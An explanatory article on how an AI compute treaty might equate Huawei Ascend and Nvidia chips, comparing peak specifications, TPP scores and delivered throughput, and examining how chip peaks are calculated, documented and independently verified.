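# Peak Specifications or Delivered Throughput: How to Equate Huawei Ascend and Nvidia Chips in an AI Compute Treaty

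## Why a compute treaty needs an exchange rate between chips

An AI compute treaty would limit the computing power that states use for artificial intelligence, much as older treaties limited the size of warships or the yield of nuclear tests. It would have to bind the United States and China above all, because most of the leading AI developers work there. Computing power suits such a treaty because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which outsiders can find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would verify compliance by locating those chips and monitoring what runs on them. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI.

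If both countries used the same chip, the cap could be a plain number of chips. For years they nearly did. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese developers trained over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, mostly from the American company Nvidia. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has since expanded production of its Ascend series. A 2026 report by the research institute Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and about 1.5 million in 2026.

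Ascend and Nvidia chips differ in speed, memory and software. A treaty that caps both countries' compute therefore needs an exchange rate, a stated number of Ascends that counts as one Nvidia chip. Negotiators could base the rate on peak performance, the most arithmetic a chip could do if it never had to wait, or on delivered throughput, the useful arithmetic it does on a real task with real software. Choosing one measure over the other can change one side's allowance by half.

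### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying grids of numbers together. The accelerator does this with many arithmetic units working in parallel. Fast memory beside them holds the weights and supplies the units with data.

Engineers rate chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of fractional numbers. One TFLOPS is a trillion of these operations per second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion per second. FLOP without "per second" is a count of operations, which researchers use to express the size of a training run.

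A chip's rated speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The H100, the Nvidia chip that most comparisons use as their yardstick, reaches about 989 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 1,979 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Shorter numbers are less exact, but many AI tasks tolerate them. Comparing speeds without checking their formats can be very misleading. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak of 2 PFLOPS (2,000 TFLOPS) with 4-bit numbers, close to the H100's FP8 rate. In FP8, the Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS, about half the H100's rate.

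Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they pass enormous amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights after each step. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. In inference, the finished model answers requests, and far fewer chips need to work together on each answer. The same chip can do both, though not equally well. Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese teams that use their Ascend chips for inference and save their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs.

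### Peak performance and delivered throughput

A chip's peak performance depends only on how many arithmetic units it has, how many operations each performs per clock cycle, and the clock speed. No chip sustains its peak on useful work, because arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. The idle time grows as a job spreads over more chips. In trials by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Blablová and Rahman, H100s reached 700 to 750 TFLOPS, or 70 to 75% of their FP16 peak, on a test that does little except multiply matrices and involves less waiting than training a whole model.

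Delivered throughput depends on the chip, software, task and operator. Its ratio to peak throughput is called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Much of the difference between Nvidia and Huawei comes from the software stack, the compilers and libraries that translate a model into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's stack is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which arrived more than a decade later. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers move their code to it.

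### TPP and the H100-equivalent

Total processing performance (TPP), a score from the US export rules for chips, corrects for the format problem by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. Scher and colleagues use the same measure in their draft treaty:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. The draft specifies "non-sparse" MacTOPS, so a chip gets no credit for skipping zeros. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second in FP16, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 at either its FP8 rate (1,000 × 8) or its FP4 rate (2,000 × 4), so the apparent tie with the H100 disappears.

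The H100-equivalent expresses this score as a multiple of the H100's. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has a listed peak of 752 TFLOPS in FP16, compared with 989 for the H100, so it counts as 0.76 of an H100. These formulas measure only hardware, so two chips with matching arithmetic units get the same TPP even if one has excellent software and the other's is barely usable. The terminology can obscure this. Scher and colleagues write of "effective computing capacity" and Epoch AI of "effective" compute, but both quantities are sums of peak figures.

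Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 give Huawei 1.5 million chips, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia. A treaty that counted chips one for one would miss most of that gap. Epoch AI warns that the H100-equivalent is an "on-paper comparison" that leaves out memory, networking, workload and software. It says Huawei's chips probably achieve less in use than their H100-equivalents suggest, because Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, but it does not estimate the shortfall. A peak-based score may also undervalue some Huawei chips on tasks where memory is the bottleneck. The 950DT, a version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but comparable memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the arithmetic units.

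### Talks and draft agreements as of late 2026

As of late November 2026, the reported results of US-China talks include no limit on computing power. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of that month they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews quoted both official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither quoted passage mentions chips. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

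Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

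Chips have entered the US-China relationship mainly through American restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expected the dialogue to produce a system for notifying incidents, but not talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow.

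The exchange rate is thus a question for people who draft treaties in advance. An early attempt, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft of November 2025 goes further and defines a unit, the H100-equivalent, as 989 TFLOPS in FP16 or a TPP of 15,824. Scher and colleagues chose this unit because they argue that a chip's speed of operation matters more than its other properties and that the H100 is a familiar reference point. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

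The main limit in that draft is on training runs. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. A limit on total operations needs no exchange rate in principle, since 10²⁴ operations are the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. But inspectors cannot count operations on machines they do not watch, so the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at their FP16 peak would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and in practice they would take longer. A peak figure is attractive for this purpose because it sets an upper bound on what a hidden cluster could do, however good its software.

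The draft contains a second exchange rate, based on memory. A cluster also falls under the rules if its memory exceeds the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added this test to make it harder to split an illicit training run among many small clusters. Each Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, against the H100's 80, so a group of 910Cs would cross the memory threshold at the 11th chip but the TPP threshold only at the 22nd. For small clusters, the draft in effect equates ten 910Cs with sixteen H100s, although each 910C is slower.

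The treaty's definitions would be hard to amend. A technical body would propose changes, but any member of an Executive Council could veto them. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so whichever country gained from the original conversion could keep it in place.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty allows each side the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, measured by either peak specifications or delivered throughput. One side holds H100s, which peak at 989.5 TFLOPS each in FP16 (half the FP8 figure of 1,979). The other holds Ascend 910Cs, assumed here to peak at 800 TFLOPS each, a round number somewhat above the 752 that Blablová and Rahman list. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the H100s run at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 45% and the Ascends at 30%.

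Under a peak rule, a cap of 100,000 H100s at 989.5 TFLOPS each is 98.95 million TFLOPS. At 800 TFLOPS per Ascend, that allows about 123,700 Ascends, or 1.24 per H100.

Under a delivered-throughput rule, each H100 counts as 989.5 × 0.45 = 445.3 TFLOPS and each Ascend as 800 × 0.30 = 240 TFLOPS. The cap becomes 44.53 million TFLOPS, which allows about 185,500 Ascends, or 1.86 per H100.

| | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 910C |
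|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip (FP16) | 989.5 TFLOPS | 800 TFLOPS |
| Assumed MFU | 45% | 30% |
| Delivered per chip | 445.3 TFLOPS | 240 TFLOPS |
| Allowance under a peak rule | 100,000 | about 123,700 |
| Allowance under a delivered rule | 100,000 | about 185,500 |

The delivered allowance is larger by a factor of 1.5, which is 45% divided by 30%. If both chips ran at the same MFU, the two rules would agree. The difference of roughly 61,800 chips is a little less than a month of Huawei's production at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate. The cap is under half a percent of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, but the ratios would be the same for a cap of any size.

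With 123,700 Ascends, the second side would deliver about 29.7 million TFLOPS, two-thirds of what the H100s deliver, so it could call the peak rule unfair. With 185,500, it would match the H100s' delivered throughput on the day of signing, but it would also have one and a half times their peak capacity, which better software could exploit later.

In the same example, replacing 800 TFLOPS with the listed 752 raises the peak allowance by about 7,900 chips, to 131,600. Raising the Ascend's MFU from 30% to 31% lowers the delivered allowance by about 6,000. Both sides can examine the specification behind a peak figure, but the MFU depends on who runs the test, and under a delivered rule the owner of the Ascends would be allowed more chips if they tested poorly.

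## How a chip's peak performance is calculated and established

The three hardware quantities that set a chip's peak performance combine by multiplication:

peak performance = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

A chip's clock is the regular electrical pulse that paces it, and its speed is measured in megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles a second) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). Peak performance is the product of three inputs, including clock speed, so anyone who has them can calculate it without testing the chip. Under a peak-based treaty, the exchange rate between two chips is the ratio of their peaks, so an 8% error in one chip's clock speed shifts one country's allowance by about 8%. Nvidia publishes most of the inputs for its chips, while Huawei publishes fewer. Some of Huawei's documents also contradict each other, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the inputs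 for its chips.

### Working out the H100's 989 TFLOPS

Nvidia builds its chips from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM in an H100 has four tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers. In its white paper *H100 Tensor Core GPU Architecture*, Nvidia (2022) lists 132 SMs for the SXM version, which goes into large AI servers. Nvidia doesn't give the number of operations per cycle there, but says each SM does twice the matrix arithmetic of an SM in the A100, the previous generation.

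A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, supplies the missing number. An A100 tensor core performs 256 multiply-adds per cycle in FP16. With four tensor cores per SM and two operations in each multiply-add, an A100 SM performs 2,048 operations per cycle, and an H100 SM performs 4,096. The rest is arithmetic:

132 SMs × 4,096 operations per cycle = 540,672 operations per cycle

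540,672 operations per cycle × 1,830 MHz = 989 TFLOPS

The clock speed is the least well supported of these inputs. The 2022 white paper, an early edition, lists the H100's clock as "Not Finalized" and its peak as a preliminary 1,000 TFLOPS, which would need about 1,850 MHz. The 1,830 MHz used above comes from dividing the final 989 TFLOPS by 540,672, so it cannot independently confirm the 989.

The PCIe version of the H100, a lower-power card for ordinary servers, allows a better check. It has 114 SMs and a published peak of 756 TFLOPS, which implies a clock of 1,620 MHz. The person who opened the forum thread had expected about 410 TFLOPS and wondered whether Nvidia had measured the 756. The card's specification lists a maximum clock of 1,755 MHz, which would give 819 TFLOPS. Participants then found a later Nvidia table showing that the general-purpose units can run at 1,755 MHz but the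 tensor cores stop at 1,620 MHz. With the tensor core clock, the formula gives the published figure. Using the maximum clock from the specification would overstate the peak by 8%.

The thread also shows the risk of using a related chip's figures to calculate peak performance. One participant applied the A100's rate per tensor core to the RTX A6000, a workstation card of the same generation, and got 310 TFLOPS, while Nvidia's figure is 154.8. Another participant explained that tensor-core rates differ between models, even within a generation. An outsider who knew the A6000's core count and clock but assumed its family's rate per core would have overestimated its performance by a factor of two.

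### Clock speeds and power limits

Published peaks use the boost clock, the highest speed at which the manufacturer lets the chip run. Under load a chip may slow down to stay within its power limit. Chips and Cheese, a website that tests processors, saw an H100 PCIe fall at times to 1,395 MHz, just under 80% of its maximum boost clock, while running small test programs. Readings from Nvidia's monitoring tool suggested that the card was hitting its 350-watt limit, particularly when it pulled data from its cache. At 1,395 MHz the formula gives 651 TFLOPS instead of 756. An A100, by contrast, went to 1,410 MHz under load and stayed there.

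A treaty could define peak performance at either the sustained clock or the boost clock. The sustained clock is closer to what the owner gets, but it varies with the cooling, the power setting and the program, so two laboratories could honestly report different values for the same card. The boost clock is a single number and gives the higher result, which suits a rule meant to limit what a chip could do. But the manufacturer chooses it. Nvidia could in principle sell the same silicon with a higher limit, and Huawei has sold similar cores at several speeds.

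Chips that share a name can also have different power limits. According to Nvidia's white paper, the SXM version of the H100 draws 700 watts and the PCIe version 350. The PCIe version has fewer active SMs and a lower tensor-core clock, and its 756 TFLOPS are about 76% of the SXM's 989. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines its unit by the SXM's figure, so 100,000 PCIe cards would count as about 76,400 H100-equivalents. If a country declared only "100,000 H100s", inspectors could not tell where its total fell between about 76,400 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Owners can also adjust the power limits, which Nvidia's H100 datasheet describes as configurable, with a range of 300 to 350 watts for the PCIe card. Lowering the limit may slow the chip in use, but it leaves the peak at boost clock unchanged.

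### Sparse figures and the choice of units

Nvidia also publishes a second set of peaks, in "effective" TFLOPS, that are twice the ordinary ones. The doubling accounts for multiplications by zero that its tensor cores can skip when a model's weights contain zeros in a suitable pattern. The ordinary peak, without the doubling, is called the dense figure.

The datasheet lists the H100's sparse FP16 figure, 1,979 TFLOPS. The 989 on the same page is the sparse figure for TF32, a different number format. Nvidia also uses a sparse figure for the DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100s, rating it at 16 PFLOPS in FP16 when its dense peak is 7.9 PFLOPS. A negotiator who compared the H100's 1,979 with the 752 that Blablová and Rahman list for the Ascend 910C would conclude that one H100 equals 2.6 Ascends. The dense comparison gives 1.3. The draft treaty and the US export rules avoid this error by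 specifying dense operations.

Manufacturers must also decide which circuits to count in the peak figure. Nvidia's 989 TFLOPS covers only the tensor cores, although the general-purpose units in each SM can also do FP16 arithmetic. By the forum thread's figures, those units provide 102 TFLOPS on the PCIe card, 14% on top of the 756 that Nvidia advertises. Huawei once made a similar choice for its Ascend chips but changed it between two generations, which made the newer chip look better on paper.

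### CSET's reconstruction of the Ascend 910 and 910B

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found this change by recalculating Huawei's performance figures from their inputs. Its analysts compared the first Ascend 910 series, from 2019, with the 910B series, which appeared in documents in 2022. They used the technical documents for both series and for more than 20 server products that contain the chips.

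An Ascend chip is a collection of AI cores. Each core has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and one or two vector units, which work on lists of numbers. CSET calculated the peak of each model in FP16 as:

peak in TFLOPS = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × active cores × clock in GHz ÷ 1,000

Most of the 8,704 operations per cycle come from the matrix unit. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, describes 4,096 circuits in each core of the first Ascend 910, each performing one FP16 multiply-add per cycle. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so these circuits perform 8,192 per cycle. The remaining 512 would then come from the vector units.

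The fastest first-generation 910 has a peak of 320 TFLOPS, and the fastest 910B reaches 400. The 910B models have fewer active cores, 20 to 25 compared with 30 to 32. CSET attributes 40 of the 80 extra TFLOPS to a faster clock, 20 to a second vector unit in each core, and 20 to a change in how Huawei counts peak performance. Huawei counted only the matrix units for the first generation, although the vector units appeared able to run at the same time, but counted both for the 910B. Under the new method the old chip would have had 340 TFLOPS, so the real improvement was 60.

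Huawei may have had a good reason to start counting the vector units. CSET suggests that programmers could not use them for machine-learning calculations on the first generation, whereas the documents for the 910B describe them as accessible. Even so, the 400 includes the vector units and the 320 does not, so a treaty that took both figures from Huawei's documents would undervalue the older chip relative to the newer one by about 6%.

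CSET's division into a half and two quarters looks approximate. Raising the old chip from 320 to 340 TFLOPS implies that its single vector unit performs about 512 operations per cycle, but the figure of 8,704 leaves the same 512 for the two vector units of a 910B core combined. Those operations account for about 24 TFLOPS of a 400 TFLOPS peak, while CSET attributes 40 to the added unit and the new accounting together. This discrepancy affects only the estimated size of the accounting change, not the evidence that it happened.

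The choice of which compute units to count would also matter for later chips. If the Ascend 910C's cores resemble the 910B's, counting only matrix units would lower its listed 752 TFLOPS to 708 and raise the peak-based exchange rate from 1.32 Ascends per H100 to 1.40. Nvidia's figure of 989 TFLOPS for the H100 leaves out the chip's general-purpose units, so a rule that treats both chips alike would either exclude the Ascend's vector units or add the general-purpose units to the H100's figure.

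### Four versions of the 910B

CSET found at least four models in the second generation, which Huawei calls the 910B1, 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4. It also used the formula to find errors in Huawei's documentation. The documents gave the 910B3 and 910B4 the same core count, work per cycle and 1.65 GHz clock, which must produce the same peak, but listed 313 TFLOPS for the 910B3 and 280 for the 910B4. When CSET replaced the 910B3's clock with the 910B2's 1.8 GHz, the formula gave exactly 313 TFLOPS, so CSET concluded that the 910B3's listed clock was a mistake.

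The formula shows only that one of the entries is wrong. Huawei could instead have misprinted the 313 TFLOPS figure, and CSET's case rests on how well 1.8 GHz fits. The 910B4 needed a similar judgement, because some documents give its clock as 1.5 GHz and others as 1.65 GHz. With 20 cores, the formula yields 261 TFLOPS at 1.5 GHz and 287 at 1.65 GHz. CSET preferred 1.65 GHz because 287 is closer to Huawei's figure of 280.

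The inputs below cover five chips in FP16 and exclude any speedup from sparsity. CSET's formula and the 910B3's peak performance imply a core count of 20 for the Ascend chips.

| Chip | Active blocks | Operations per block per cycle | Clock | Formula | Published peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 108 SMs | 2,048 | 1,410 MHz | 312 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 114 SMs | 4,096 | 1,620 MHz | 756 TFLOPS | 756 TFLOPS |
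| Nvidia H100 SXM | 132 SMs | 4,096 | 1,830 MHz (implied) | 989 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| Ascend 910B3 | 20 cores | 8,704 | 1,800 MHz (corrected) | 313 TFLOPS | 313 TFLOPS |
| Ascend 910B4 | 20 cores | 8,704 | 1,650 MHz (disputed) | 287 TFLOPS | 280 TFLOPS |

The A100 and the 910B3 have almost the same peak performance, although the A100 has 108 processing blocks and the 910B3 has 20. Block counts from different manufacturers can't be compared without knowing how much each block does per cycle.

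CSET believes that Huawei reduced the 910B1, the fastest model, from 25 active cores to 24 without changing its name. CSET found no published performance figure for the 24-core version. At the same clock speed, losing one core would lower the peak from 400 TFLOPS to 384.

Huawei's chip names are ambiguous. The first generation includes the Ascend 910 B, with a space, and the 910 B Pro, while the second generation is the Ascend 910B. A treaty annex that listed "910B" without a model number could refer to chips from either generation. Within the second generation alone, peaks range from 280 to 400 TFLOPS, and the 910B4 has 32 gigabytes of memory while the other models have 64.

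### Three published peaks for the 910C

The published peak of the Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B, varies by source. CSET saw early documents that listed 50 cores for the top version, the 910C1. Later editions listed 24, the same as the 910B1. CSET took this as a sign that Huawei had abandoned its plan to double the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing trouble.

The 910C that reached customers had roughly double the 910B's performance. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system of 384 such chips with 300 PFLOPS of dense compute in BF16, a 16-bit format like FP16, or about 780 TFLOPS per chip. The paper's estimates of how many chips Huawei could make from its stock of dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, imply that each 910C contains two dies.

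The 910B's inputs, applied to two dies, can account for the published figures. Two dies with 24 active cores each, running at 1.8 GHz, give 48 × 8,704 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 752 TFLOPS, the figure in Blablová and Rahman. Two dies with 25 cores each give 783 TFLOPS, close to the average for the 384-chip system. The 800 TFLOPS figure that also circulates is twice the 910B1's peak of 400. A difference of one core per die is therefore enough to explain most of the disagreement, though these matches do not prove which version Huawei sold, and it may have sold more than one.

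Under a cap of 100,000 H100s, a peak of 780 TFLOPS would allow about 126,900 Ascends, roughly midway between the allowances for 752 and 800. Huawei's own roadmap, in the version that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* reproduced in September 2026, does not settle which peak is correct. It gives the 910C's memory and bandwidth, but its performance columns cover only FP8 and FP4, which the 910C does not support, and both cells are blank.

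### Looking inside the chip

When documents are missing or unreliable, outside engineers can do a teardown, opening the package and photographing the die to see how many cores the manufacturer built. CSET reports that the first Ascend 910 has a compute die of 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, with each core measuring 1.9 by 3 millimetres.

Counting the cores in a photograph of a die overstates the chip's peak if the manufacturer has disabled some of them. Chipmakers routinely do this so they can sell dies that have a few defective cores. The full H100 die has 144 SMs. Nvidia activates 132 in the SXM version and 114 in the PCIe version, so counting every SM on a PCIe card's die would overstate its peak by 26%. For the 910B, CSET could not tell whether Huawei had kept the 32-core die and disabled up to 12 cores, or designed a smaller die to get more chips from each silicon wafer. If a 910B3 has 32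 physical cores, activating all of them at its current clock speed would raise its peak from 313 to 501 TFLOPS.

The area of the die would be a clue to how many cores it contains. CSET estimated that a 26-core version of the first die would shrink from 456 to 422 square millimetres, other things being equal, but Huawei also enlarged the shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, which takes up space. Besides the core count, a treaty body would need evidence, perhaps from the manufacturer's test records or from tests on sample chips, that nobody could switch disabled cores back on.

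Teardowns can also correct conclusions drawn from documents. CSET believed that the Chinese firm SMIC made the 910B, and said the reduced core count was likely due to SMIC's low yield or limited capacity. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910B and 910C chips, and that every one contained dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If those samples were typical, SMIC's yields cannot explain the core counts of most 910Bs. CSET's performance calculation still holds, because it depends on active cores and clock speeds, not on who made the chip.

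Microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure one property of a chip, can show how many cores are active without anyone opening the hardware. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis ran them on a variant of the Ascend 950PR, a 2026 Huawei chip. The variant, labelled 950PR_9579, has 28 matrix cores and 128 gibibytes of memory.

One of Shan and Patel's tests was a pointer chase, a program that reads a chain of memory locations, each holding the address of the next. Each read must finish before the next can start, so the program's running time shows how long each read takes. They ran more and more copies at once. Each read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The sudden doubling suggests that the chip had run out of cores and made the extra copies wait for a second turn. They inferred a limit of 56 vector cores,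 which fits 28 matrix cores with two vector cores each.

They then ran a pointer chase on each core separately and compared the timings at matching addresses. The cores fell into two groups, consistent with a chip made of two dies. Next they timed one core while another either moved data or did work that needed no memory. If the first core slowed down only when the other was moving data, the two shared part of the route to memory. By repeating this test they worked out which cores sit together, although the positions in their diagram are schematic.

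Timing tests of this kind do not depend on the manufacturer's description of the chip, so they are useful to an inspector who distrusts that description. They supply the first input of the formula. The clock and the work per cycle need separate measurements, such as the rate of a long run of matrix multiplications confined to a single core. An inspector would also have to make sure that the software running the tests did not hide some of the cores, since Huawei's own drivers sit between the program and the chip.

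### Many chips under one name

Huawei's management tool listed the chip that Shan and Patel tested as just "Ascend950PR". It also displayed the amount of memory, but its summary screen didn't show the core count or variant number. Those details matter because Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and its sibling, the 950DT, with different core counts, memory stacks and cache sizes. They think some exist only for testing or in simulation.

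Shan and Patel attribute the variety to manufacturing. Only some dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, while others have defects or fall short on speed or power. Manufacturers sort chips by quality and sell the weaker ones as lesser models, a practice called binning. Shan and Patel write that Nvidia bins only compute dies, whereas Huawei also bins memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute, so more combinations reach the market.

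A product that Huawei has launched illustrates the gap between a name and a specification. Its roadmap gives the 950PR a peak of 2 PFLOPS in FP4, with 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. In March 2026 the company launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with a 950PR on it; TrendForce, a market research firm, gives the date as 21 March. According to TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer*, Huawei claims these figures for the card:

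| | Roadmap 950PR | Atlas 350 card | Card as share of roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 78% |
| Memory | 128 GB | 112 GB | 88% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s | 88% |

Binning would explain the lower peak. The full Ascend 950 design has 36 matrix cores, so a chip with 28 active at the same clock would reach 28/36 of 2 PFLOPS, or 1.56 PFLOPS. The chip that Shan and Patel tested had 28, but it had 128 gibibytes of memory and the card has 112 gigabytes, so the two are probably different variants with the same core count. If Huawei also sells the full version, this suggests that the name "950PR" covers at least three specifications.

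The roadmap did not change to reflect the card. Six months after the launch, the table in Tom's Hardware still listed 2 PFLOPS and 128 gigabytes, the same values as in its earlier table of Huawei's plans. Under TPP, which accounts for bit length, the 950PR counts as 0.51 of an H100 using the roadmap figure and 0.39 using the Atlas 350's figure. A cap of 100,000 H100s would therefore allow about 197,800 950PRs using the roadmap figure or 253,600 using the Atlas 350's.

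If the treaty used the roadmap figure and Huawei shipped only 28-core chips, China would receive 22% less computing power than the cap allowed. If it used the figure for the Atlas 350, China could fill its quota with full-specification chips and hold 28% more than the cap allowed. Assigning a score to each variant would solve the problem only if inspectors could tell the variants apart in a data centre, and a tool that displays only "Ascend950PR" does not help much.

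Plans for future chips are even less reliable. Huawei's earlier roadmap listed the Ascend 970, due in 2028, at a peak of 8 PFLOPS in FP4 and 4 PFLOPS in FP8. By September 2026 Huawei had raised the FP4 figure to 14 and lowered the FP8 figure to 3.6. It had also doubled the planned FP4 peak of one version of the Ascend 960 and marked the Ascend 980's figures as preliminary. Nvidia also published a preliminary figure for the H100 before the product came out, but that figure, 1,000 TFLOPS, was within about 1% of the final one. A treaty that included scores for unreleased chips in its text would need a way to revise them, and a veto over amendments, like the one in the MIRI draft, would make that harder.

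### Laboratory confirmation

The United States has already written independent testing of chip specifications into law. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule opened a route for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences for such exports, but the rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided the exporter met a list of conditions.

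One condition was a laboratory check before each shipment left the country. The exporter had to declare the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) and memory capacity, plus its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. It also had to explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch. A qualified laboratory then had to confirm that the first four specifications were at or below the declared values, and the exporter had to submit the certificate to the bureau. The laboratory could test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, as long as it chose the sample itself.

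Under the rule, a testing laboratory had to have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests on US territory, and be free of control by any company based in China or other listed countries. It could hold no financial stake in any party to the sale and could earn only its testing fee from the export. The bureau could disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

Several parts of this would carry over to a treaty. Checking that a chip performs "at or below" its declared score is the right test, because an owner under a peak-based cap gains from a chip that is faster than declared. Sampling keeps the work manageable, and the requirement to explain changed specifications would expose a case like the 910B1, which lost a core but kept its name. The bureau also set a quota in peak terms, under which the total TPP of a model exported to China could not exceed half the total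 shipped to American customers for use in the United States. That quota needed no exchange rate, though, since it compared each model only with itself.

Other parts of the American scheme would not carry over to a treaty. Under that scheme, the US government trusted American laboratories to test chips sold by firms under its jurisdiction. A treaty would need each country's chips tested by people the other government trusts, possibly by both sides working together on the same samples. Huawei might object that a detailed examination would reveal its designs to a rival, and Nvidia might have the same worry. That concern doesn't come up when the laboratory and the manufacturer are in the same country and the manufacturer wants the sale.

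Confirming that a peak is "at or below" a given value is also difficult, and the bureau left the method to the laboratory. A matrix test gives only a lower bound on a chip's peak. In the SemiAnalysis trials that Blablová and Rahman cite, H100s reached 700 to 750 TFLOPS on such a test, so a laboratory that relied on it could have certified an H100 as a 750-TFLOPS chip. To establish the upper limit, the laboratory has to use the formula and verify its inputs: how many cores respond, how much each can do per cycle, and how fast the clock can run. The test result then serves as a consistency check, since a chip that exceeds its calculated peak has an undeclared core or a higher clock than its documents list.

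### A ceiling that software cannot raise

Once the inputs are settled, no software can exceed the peak, because each arithmetic circuit completes a fixed number of operations per cycle. Better software reduces the cycles in which circuits are idle, and a chip with no idle cycles is at its peak. If an Ascend 910C has a peak of 752 TFLOPS in FP16, a cluster of 10,000 can perform at most 7.52 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The cluster would need at least 37 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

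The ceiling applies to one number format at a time. TechInsights reports that each circuit in the first Ascend 910 can do two multiply-adds per cycle with 8-bit integers but only one in FP16, so the chip's ceiling is twice as high in the 8-bit format. The ceiling also assumes a fixed clock speed and a fixed set of active cores. A manufacturer could raise the ceiling by increasing the clock limit or reactivating disabled cores, so an inspector would need to control those settings as well as read them. The ceiling does not apply to sparse performance figures, because they count operations that the chip skips.

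Programmers can also find ways to train a model with fewer operations. The chip's peak performance stays the same, but its owner gets more out of each operation, on Nvidia and Ascend chips alike.

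## How delivered throughput is measured

Nobody can work out delivered throughput from a chip's specifications alone. Someone has to run a model on the chips and time it. For training, engineers count how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a cluster processes per second and convert the tokens into arithmetic:

delivered throughput = tokens per second × model operations per token

MFU = delivered throughput ÷ (number of chips × peak per chip)

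Model operations are the multiplications and additions that the model's mathematics requires. Chips usually do more operations than these, because software sometimes repeats a calculation to avoid storing its result. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) uses MFU instead of the operation rate measured on the hardware, because that rate depends on the system and the implementation. A program that did every calculation twice would double the measured rate without training the model any faster.

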